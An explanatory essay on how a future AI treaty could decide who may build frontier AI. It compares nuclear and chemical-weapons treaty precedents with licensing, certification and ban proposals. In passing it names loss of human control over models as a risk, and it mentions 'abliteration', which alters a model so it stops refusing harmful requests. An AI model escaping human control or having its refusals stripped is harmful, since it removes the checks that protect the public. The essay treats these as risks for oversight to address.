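# Licensing AI companies instead of ranking states in proposed AI treaties

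## How nuclear and chemical treaties reach private companies

An international treaty on artificial intelligence would have to settle who may build the most capable systems. The best-known precedent for rationing a dangerous technology, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, sorts states into two classes with different rights. An AI treaty could do the same, an approach called state-level tiering. It could also sort companies, which is called company-level tiering. Only companies that meet a safety and security standard would receive a licence to work on frontier AI, wherever they have their headquarters. A licence here means conditional, revocable permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and any work that aims to surpass them.

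No AI treaty that licenses companies or ranks states exists. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention affect what private companies do, even though no company is a party to either.

### Why a company cannot ordinarily join

A state party is a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty. A state usually does this by signing the treaty and then ratifying it, which means confirming the signature under its own constitutional procedure. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, opens membership to "all States" and to no one else.

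Companies normally cannot become parties to treaties, although international organisations such as the European Union can join some. Most treaty obligations require a party to pass laws, police a territory or control a border, which a company cannot do. Some treaties do give companies rights. Investment treaties, for example, often let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government, but this does not make the investor a party to the treaty.

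Negotiators who want to change what a company does therefore have to work through a state, usually the company's home state, whose law and courts have practical control over it. How far that state is legally responsible if the company breaks the rules anyway is a separate question.

### The two classes of the NPT

Article IX also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The cut-off fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a device, and no state can qualify through anything it has done since. India tested a device in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons. It has stayed out, as have Pakistan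 and Israel. Changing the definition would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block under Article VIII.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states promise not to make, receive or seek nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others get them, but Article III does not require them to accept safeguards on their own activities.

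In exchange, Article IV recognises the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, along with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. Article V, now only of historical interest, promised non-nuclear states any benefits from peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, such as excavation, at a price that excluded research and development costs. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline.

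In this bargain, the non-nuclear states' promise took effect at once and inspectors check it, whereas the disarmament promise is only a duty to negotiate. This difference is the root of the haves-and-have-nots problem, the complaint that a treaty lets some states keep a powerful technology while denying it to others. The parties still decided in 1995 to keep the treaty in force indefinitely.

The NPT reaches private companies through its safeguards, which apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities on a non-nuclear state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control elsewhere, whoever owns the material. A private reactor operator in such a state must accept inspections because its government joined the treaty. An identical operator in one of the five nuclear-weapon states has no such duty under Article III. A company's treatment therefore depends on the class of its home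 state, regardless of its own safety record.

### One rule for all states, and inspectors in private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, applies the same rules to every party. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries it out. No party may develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and any party that has them must destroy them (OPCW, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 2025). Eight states declared stockpiles, and the last of them, the United States, finished destroying its own in July 2023. The convention has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

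A ban on chemical weapons would be hard to check without looking at industry, because ordinary factories make and use many of the same ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists agents with little or no peaceful purpose, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 lists those it does make at that scale. The convention also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted organic chemicals on a large scale and might be able to switch to making chemicals for weapons.

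A treaty reaches a private company in four steps, and in most of them the company deals with its own government. First, the treaty places duties on the state. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare its relevant chemicals and facilities every year, a rule quoted in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Article VII requires each party to adopt national measures to carry out the convention.

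The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches British companies through a national law, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how the Act works. Companies, universities and individuals that work with certain toxic chemicals must give the government the information it requests and admit OPCW inspectors. Anyone who wants to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals also needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, and only two of those could produce the chemicals. The convention limits Britain as a whole to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the government uses the licences to stay within that limit. Companies are therefore already licensed under a treaty that puts all states in a single class, although the home state does the licensing.

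The company then declares its activities to the British national authority, an office inside the department. The authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025, 66 of them reported large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals, nine reported Schedule 2 activities above the threshold, and 253 reported smaller amounts of scheduled chemicals, which the OPCW sees only as a national total. The authority compiles the returns and sends them to the OPCW as a declaration from the United Kingdom, not from the companies.

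The last step is inspection. The OPCW made five routine visits to Britain in 2025, three to industrial producers and two to government facilities at Porton Down. The state is involved even at this stage. In India, according to the national authority, NACWC, escort officers arrive before the international team to get the plant ready, and someone from the plant then briefs the inspectors.

The system covers several thousand sites worldwide. The table shows the facilities that states had declared by the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and the inspections of 2025 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

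| Type of facility | Declarable, end of 2024 | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

The 5,072 sites open to inspection are in 80 states. The 200 inspections took place in 39 of them and covered about 4% of the sites in a year. The most dangerous sites are inspected far more often, with a visit every two or three years for a Schedule 1 facility and roughly every 33 years for an ordinary chemical plant. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 in 2020 and 2021. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its Director-General has warned that travel costs and restrictions in several states may prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

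Routine inspections mostly find paperwork problems. Of the 200 inspections in 2024, 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration in 108. States are the larger weakness. Of the 90 states with activities to declare for 2024, 21 filed late. A company has no domestic duty to declare anything unless its state has passed a law to carry out the convention. Among the 24 states in the UN conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 have comprehensive laws, five have partial laws and five have none (two of those five are not parties to the convention).

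A government can also lie, as Syria's did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW later confirmed that the Assad government had tried to mislead it about the extent of its secret weapons programme. Any party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though none ever has. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

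### Where AI strains the model

It was natural for the NPT to divide states into classes because governments built the nuclear arsenals, but frontier AI is built by companies. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, and counted 40 from American institutions, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. That count is two years old, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier". Only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build frontier models.

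This concentration would make checking easier, since an inspectorate with a fraction of the OPCW's staff could visit every frontier developer several times a year. Getting agreement would probably be harder. Eighty states have chemical sites open to inspection, so many governments accept the burden at home and gain from seeing others accept it. With frontier AI, two governments would carry most of the burden, and if either stayed out, a treaty that works through national law would not reach that country's companies. Most of the remaining states would be promising not to do something that none of their companies can do yet, which is uncomfortably close to the position of the non-nuclear states in 1968.

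Chemical inspectors also have a simpler job than AI inspectors would. They check that nobody at a plant is turning its lawful product into a banned weapon, but a frontier model can be both the lawful product and the source of danger. The Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration by governments and AI companies, names as risks the misuse of models in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over models. Its full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also mentions "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded a model can attempt this at home, away from any site listed on a declaration form.

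Timing is a further difficulty. Under the chemical convention, declarations of past activities are due up to 90 days after the end of the year they cover. An AI developer can train a model, use it internally and start on its successor in less time than that. An AI treaty could still use the four steps, but declarations would have to come before a training run, and inspectors would need access during it.

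### Company signatures on pledges

AI companies sign some international documents, but this does not make them members of a treaty or an international body. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignores them may harm its reputation but does not breach a treaty.

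The Paris Call goes a little further in form, because heads of government and chief executives signed the same text. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four of the companies are American (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI). The others are Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere (Canada), Domyn (Italy), Mistral AI (France), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). Several of the companies do not build frontier models. Hugging Face, for example, is mainly a platform for sharing models that others have built.

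The Dutch government's version of the list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian text does not. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on a single authentic text before anyone ratified it.

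Developers who signed the Paris Call commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, which leaves the matter to national law. The text contains no deadlines or penalties and gives inspectors no right of entry. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

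Neither the United States nor China appears on either list of countries. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have therefore made promises that the United States has not, and their signatures do not require any American authority to write a standard or check compliance with one. Google and Meta signed in Seoul but appear on neither list of companies, and the Seoul commitments did not require them to sign again.

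## Four ways an AI treaty could decide who may build

A treaty with more force than the Seoul and Paris pledges would have to determine who may do frontier work, and it could do this in four basic ways. It could rank states. It could create an international body that licenses companies, or require each state to license its own companies to a common standard. Or it could create an international body that certifies states, allowing their companies to trade AI products and buy advanced chips. All four would bind only states, because companies cannot join treaties. They differ in who makes the decision about a particular company and who can later reverse it.

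### The four designs

State-level tiering, the NPT's approach, ranks states and allows only those in the upper class to host frontier work. Negotiators fix the classes in the treaty text, so there is no application process. A company in an upper-class state needs no permission under the treaty, although its own government may require it, while a company in a lower-class state has no way to get permission. Taking away a state's rank would require amending the treaty, unless the treaty defined the upper class by a test that could be repeated. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten states that the previous board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar test in an AI treaty would let new states enter the upper class, but it would also give governments a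 reason to race for a place, which the NPT's early cut-off date prevented.

Under international licensing, an international body licenses companies directly. Each state party makes frontier work illegal on its territory without the body's licence, so the treaty binds the state and national law binds the company. Any company in a state party may apply, though the treaty might also require a state to sponsor the company by vouching for it and taking on duties to supervise it. The body can suspend or withdraw the licence even if the company's home state objects. If the body issued only one licence, the holder would have a monopoly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a monopoly on artificial general intelligence, held by an international project.

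Under national licensing, the treaty sets a minimum standard and each state promises to apply it to its own companies. Pilots' licences work like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the standards, and national aviation authorities issue the licences. An AI company would apply to the regulator of the state where it works, and only that state's authorities and courts could take the licence away. Other governments could still accuse the state of breaking the treaty.

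Certification adds an international check on national regulators. A state applies, and an international body examines whether its AI rules meet the agreed standard and whether it enforces them. A state that passes receives jurisdictional certification. Trager and colleagues propose a body that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on restricting chip sales, and would let a state that had lost access regain it by complying again.

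A company in a certified state can lose permission to build if its national regulator withdraws its licence or the international body withdraws the state's certificate. Losing the certificate would hurt every AI company in the country, including the careful ones.

A state can also leave a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers an agreement that caps the computation used in training and recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave roughly as fast as an outsider could build one. A state leaves by choice, unlike most companies that lose a licence. But if a state left a treaty based on international licensing, its companies' licences would also lose most of their force, because the licensing body's decisions take effect through national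 law. If the United States left, the body could regulate OpenAI and Anthropic only through their operations in other member states.

### Why national licensing is not full company-level tiering

Only international licensing is full company-level tiering, because it separates licensed from unlicensed companies wherever they are based. Ranking states ignores a company's own record. Certification also ranks states, but by the quality of their regulation, which a government can improve, rather than by a status fixed in the treaty. National licensing separates licensed from unlicensed companies one country at a time, so two laboratories with the same security and test results could get opposite decisions from two regulators, and a laboratory in a country without a regulator could get no decision.

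People confuse national with international licensing because in both, a company applies, passes tests against a shared standard and receives a licence. Briefs by ControlAI, a campaign group, propose independent national AI regulators with the power to license frontier developers. This is national licensing, because each country's regulator would decide about the companies under its own jurisdiction, though it sounds like company-level tiering.

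The difference between national and international licensing matters when governments disagree about a company. Suppose the American regulator licenses a laboratory that experts elsewhere consider careless. Under national licensing, the laboratory keeps working while governments argue about whether the United States has broken the treaty. Under international licensing, the international body can order the laboratory to stop, and the United States breaks the treaty if it does not enforce the order. National licensing also lets a government refuse a licence to a company it dislikes, even if the company meets the standard, and the company could appeal only to that country's courts.

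The United States came close to national licensing in the summer of 2026, without a treaty. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and received clearance for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, and that a president could use such a system to favour some companies and punish others. The think tank is a firm critic of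 the administration, but the events support its description reasonably well. A treaty based on national licensing would give other governments a published standard to cite in such a case, but the US government would still make the decision.

### Licensing a company, a model, a training run or a data centre

The American government was giving or refusing permission to release particular models. It was not deciding whether Anthropic or OpenAI could do frontier work at all. A treaty has the same choice to make, whoever issues the licences:

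- A company licence lets an organisation do frontier work in general, as long as its security, staff and procedures meet the standard.
- A model licence covers one system, usually its release.
- A training-run licence covers one planned use of computing power and comes before the run starts. Belfield compares it to the approval that regulators require for a rocket launch.
- A data-centre licence covers the hardware, and its holder may not be an AI developer.

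One AI project may need several licences, held by different companies. In an example from Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need separate licences to train a model there and to release it. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. The data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms, so cloud providers would help enforce the other licences. A treaty can also restrict training runs without licensing anyone. The draft agreement between the United States and China described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets thresholds above which the parties would monitor or prohibit training.

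The thresholds for training runs and data centres cannot be compared directly, because a training run is measured by its total computation, in FLOP, and a data centre by its speed, in FLOP per second. ControlAI would require a licence for data centres faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A centre at that speed would need almost 32 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a common threshold for a frontier training run. The rule would therefore cover many centres that could not carry out such a run alone. That might be sensible, since a developer could link several of them, but it would mean many more licences.

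Most proposals to regulate frontier AI apply to individual models or training runs. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should instead apply to large developers as organisations.

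The amount of computation used in training has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved its answers by using more computation while working on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from a training run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using extra computation when the model runs. It still describes thresholds as useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

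The total is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether it includes the computation used to produce artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that a developer had to repeat. They would also have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, since developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models. If dangerous abilities triggered the rules instead, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

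The most important argument for company licences is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own two models that are dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills do not usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

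One illustrative proposal would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company might try to avoid coverage by dividing the spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating firms under common control as one. An attempt would also be hard to hide because there are so few frontier developers.

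A treaty could not adopt this proposal unchanged. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about American law and do not argue for licences in particular. The requirements they discuss range from public disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants. A spending threshold is also harder to use across borders, because a billion dollars pays for more researchers in some countries than in others and a state-owned laboratory may not publish its accounts. A developer that reached the frontier while spending less than the threshold would not be covered. Even a company licence must define the work that unlicensed companies may not do, which brings back part of the problem of defining models and runs.

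Regulators may also hesitate to withdraw a company licence, because doing so could stop all of the company's frontier work. The most workable arrangement is probably to license companies on their security and internal procedures, and to approve the largest training runs separately.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the four designs to five companies that are hard cases. It assumes that every state involved has joined the treaty and that the treaty has no special rule for any of them.

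| Case | Ranking states | International licensing | National licensing | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified start-up in a lower-class state with no AI industry | Cannot do frontier work | Applies to the international body | Waits for its government to create a regulator | Waits for its government to obtain a certificate |
| Laboratory that moves its headquarters | Its rights may change with the new state's class | Keeps its licence | May need a new licence | May need a new licence, and a certified home state to keep its trade |
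| Firm with data centres in three countries | May train only in upper-class states | Needs one licence | Deals with up to three regulators | Needs all three states to have certificates to import chips |
| State-owned laboratory | Has the same rights as private companies in its state | Applies like any other company | Gets its licence from its owner | Gets its licence from its owner, whose regulation the body checks |
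| Developer that publishes its model weights | May put its state in breach of a promise not to share | Can lose its licence | Can lose its licence, if its home state acts | Can lose its licence, and may endanger its state's certificate |

In principle, the start-up does best under international licensing. It can apply without waiting for its government to build a regulator, though the government still has to ban unlicensed work and enforce the licensing body's decisions. Certification can work almost as well for the start-up. Trager and colleagues would let an international body monitor companies for a government that asked, while the government supplied the legal penalties. A small state could then obtain a certificate without employing its own AI inspectors, but the start-up would still depend on its government to request the monitoring.

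Moving a headquarters can be mostly paperwork, whereas building a new data centre takes months, so rules based only on where a company is registered would be easy to avoid. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries whose weak rules would attract AI developers as tax havens attract money. He also describes national rules that cover both systems trained in a country and companies with headquarters there. Such rules would still apply to a laboratory that moved its head office but left its machines behind. Under international licensing, moving the head office should make little difference unless the new home state is outside the treaty. The licence would then have to lapse, because no government would be bound to enforce its conditions at the new head office.

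A company with data centres in three countries could hide a large training run by splitting it among them. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and the company divided a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each national regulator would see a run of only half the threshold and would need figures from the other two to discover the breach. Trager and colleagues recognise this danger and would require data centres to report frontier training, which would help regulators notice a split run. An international body that licensed the whole company could require it to report the total. If the treaty ranked states instead, negotiators would have to specify whether a company from an upper-class state may train in a lower-class one. The table assumes that it may not.

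State-owned laboratories are difficult for every design because the government that has to enforce the rules also owns the laboratory. International licensing at least gives the first decision to someone else, but refusing a licence would amount to an accusation against the government that has to carry out the refusal. The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. A state-owned laboratory that sells a chatbot would fall under the rules, but its government could take a project outside them by transferring the work to the defence ministry. International licensing would have the same gap if the treaty exempted military work.

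Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Withdrawing a licence normally works by making the holder stop, but once a developer has published the weights, other people have copies they can keep using. ControlAI would require a licence to build applications on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the changes did not make it much more capable. A regulator could enforce this against a known company, but would struggle to enforce it against an unknown person who had downloaded the weights. Import bans have a similar weakness because customs officers cannot stop a download. To have much effect, any of the four designs would have to control publication in advance, for example by requiring developers to get approval before releasing weights.

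Publishing model weights would cause particular trouble in a treaty that ranks states. If upper-class states promised not to share frontier AI, as the NPT's nuclear-weapon states promised not to share their weapons, they would have to stop their own companies from publishing frontier weights, which anyone in a lower-class state could download.

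## What the published proposals say about who would hold a licence

Ten proposals published since 2023 show which of the four designs have supporters. Six come from researchers and campaigners and four from the leaders of AI companies. None clearly gives an international body the power to license companies, although two from OpenAI are vague enough to allow it. Most would leave decisions about a company to its own government. The others would reserve frontier work for one international project or ban it for everyone.

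### From an international authority to a single laboratory

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would cover any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a project met safety standards and restrict deployment.

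This is close to international licensing, because the authority would deal with individual projects. But Altman and his colleagues did not give a figure for the threshold or explain whether a developer would need permission before it started training. They expected companies to adopt the rules voluntarily at first and individual countries to implement them later. That suggests a larger role for national governments than the comparison with the nuclear agency implies.

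*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty, leaves the regulation of companies to national governments. It sets two thresholds for the computation used to develop a system. Above 10²¹ FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", each state party must regulate developers and users, who have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security rules and outside audits. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", each state party must ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems for civilian and military purposes. The draft does not require states to issue licences between the two thresholds, though licensing would be an obvious way to regulate developers and users.

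Licence holders under this treaty would not be doing frontier work. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the Moratorium Threshold. The ban covers possession and use as well as training, so taken literally, it would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which it was already selling.

Miotti's draft obliges states to negotiate an international agency "in good faith" but sets no deadline, as the NPT does for disarmament. The agency would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and study how to control very powerful AI. It could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that "they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. It is unclear whether "they" means the agency's own researchers or developers in general. Negotiators would have to settle this, because it determines who could build first when the moratorium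 ended.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which Miotti co-wrote the same year, does specify who would build advanced AI (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). Only a consortium created by treaty could train AI above a set amount of computation. Signatories would require cloud providers to block larger training runs by anyone else, and would withhold advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for safer designs. It would build more capable systems only after it had proved the existing ones safe.

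MAGIC would in effect hold the world's only licence, and nobody could apply for another. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical images or detect fraud. Individual researchers, rather than companies, would qualify for frontier work. MAGIC would select them for expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to include people from many countries.

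Hausenloy and colleagues exclude companies because they think checking a finished model is too late. An AI system may become dangerous during training, so somebody has to watch the process constantly and be able to stop it, which they believe requires a central facility. They admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The plan does not propose using existing companies' laboratories in this network, although they would be natural candidates.

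The argument for constant supervision is reasonable, but it does not by itself require a monopoly, because inspectors could be stationed in several companies' data centres, especially as so few companies build frontier models. A stronger argument for a monopoly is that it would end the race between developers, which would continue if several companies were licensed.

The joint laboratory has been a popular idea. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and describes two more versions, both of which would give the laboratory rights that no company could obtain. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues set thresholds by risk instead of computation. An international laboratory would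 take over development once the risk was no longer tolerable, and work with an unacceptable risk would stop until adequate controls existed.

### National regulators under international rules

The most explicit licensing scheme, in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, is national. It would license data centres, applications and the training of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. To get a training licence, a developer would have to present a risk-reduction plan that matched the Seoul commitments, including a procedure for shutting down a system that became too dangerous. Governments would turn their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, into independent regulators.

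ControlAI would forbid even licensed companies from building AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, or AI that improves or develops other AI systems. Read strictly, the second ban would stop a developer from using an AI coding tool on its next model. The regulator could punish violations by withdrawing licences, deleting systems and pursuing criminal charges. It would take advice on keeping its decisions in line with global standards, but no international body could overrule them.

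Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would add obligations between states. It would cover civilian and military models above a compute threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes would test each model during development, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike the plans for a joint laboratory, this treaty would not exempt any international project.

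It is less clear whose finding would count. The paper's abstract describes an international network of institutes with authority to pause development, but the recommended provisions make states ultimately responsible for enforcing a pause. Neither explains what would happen if the British institute objected to an American model and the American institute did not. Secrecy would probably favour the home state. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings and a security clearance, and the review cites work suggesting that an institute may get both only for models developed in its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept the home institute's results.

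This is therefore closer to national than to international licensing, though it is not quite licensing. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the institutes have to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The treaty describes a power to pause work, but it does not require the developer to hold a permit before starting.

Belfield's proposal combines the designs most fully. It includes national approval of training runs, limits on chip sales to states, and a rule that only developers that accept oversight could accumulate the chips they need. An International AI Agency would write common standards and monitor whether states and companies follow them. It would watch individual companies and data centres, whereas the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would certify states. Belfield describes this difference as a matter of degree.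 The agency might eventually send inspectors into data centres, but national regulators would still decide whether a training run could begin.

One technology in Belfield's plan, "multiparty control", could give foreigners a more direct say. The chips reserved for a large training run would not start until every party had approved the run cryptographically, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. If governments held the keys, a company would need permission from several states, whatever its own regulator decided. Engineers would first have to build these controls into new generations of chips. Belfield presents the controls mainly as a way to discourage smuggling.

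The last institution Belfield proposes is a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, possibly including Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, would train frontier models together. It would start with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. A company would then have to join the partnership to do frontier work, and its home state's alliances would largely decide whether it could. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He partly models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts participating countries into three tiers that reflect their financial contributions and affect how much technology they receive.

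Belfield scores private, national and allied projects against seven criteria. The allied project scores highest on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility between states and resistance to misuse. The national project scores highest on security, and the private project only on feasibility. The scores are his own judgements, and he treats the question as open.

The proposals rest partly on a forecast of cost. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run might use 10²⁹ FLOP, on infrastructure costing hundreds of billions of dollars. If that is right, very few companies could afford to make use of a licence, even if every company were legally eligible for one.

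### A ban with exceptions for activities

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Of the published drafts, this one comes closest to giving foreign officials a decision about a company's work, but it also forbids frontier development. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form the coalition's first Executive Council.

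The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for states and for everyone under their jurisdiction. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been over the limit. Between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. Unlike Miotti's draft, the treaty would let people keep using these models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

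This leaves no class of developers with permission to do frontier work. A technical body could authorise exceptions for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including some runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Exceptions would depend on a run's purpose, so a company could not earn a general right to do frontier work through good security or a clean record. Either member of the Executive Council could veto an exception.

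Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require permission. The home state would report the planned run to the technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be present at the data centre, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list, and either could refuse or demand changes. The technical body could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

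A French company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, and the French government could not overrule either. Companies everywhere would face the same limits, but their governments would have unequal power to enforce or relax them. Unlike the NPT, which ranks states by what they may possess, the draft ranks them by their power to decide. It allows other states to join the Executive Council but does not promise any of them a seat.

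Scher and colleagues consider licensing and reject it. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If so, an inspector could confirm that a laboratory had followed its procedures, but not that its next system would be safe. This is a serious objection to licensing anyone to build superintelligence, but a weaker one to licensing less capable systems, where inspectors can look for specific problems such as poor security. Their draft agreement relies on inspectors' judgement for training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

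The ban would last until conditions were safer, perhaps for decades. The draft mentions a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution as one possible condition for lifting it. The first permitted developer after the ban might therefore look more like MAGIC than like a licensed company.

### How thresholds change who needs permission

Scholefield and colleagues found that international proposals generally set lower thresholds than national laws. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes 10²⁵ for an international agreement. Miotti's Danger Threshold, at 10²¹, is a hundred thousand times lower than the threshold in Biden's order.

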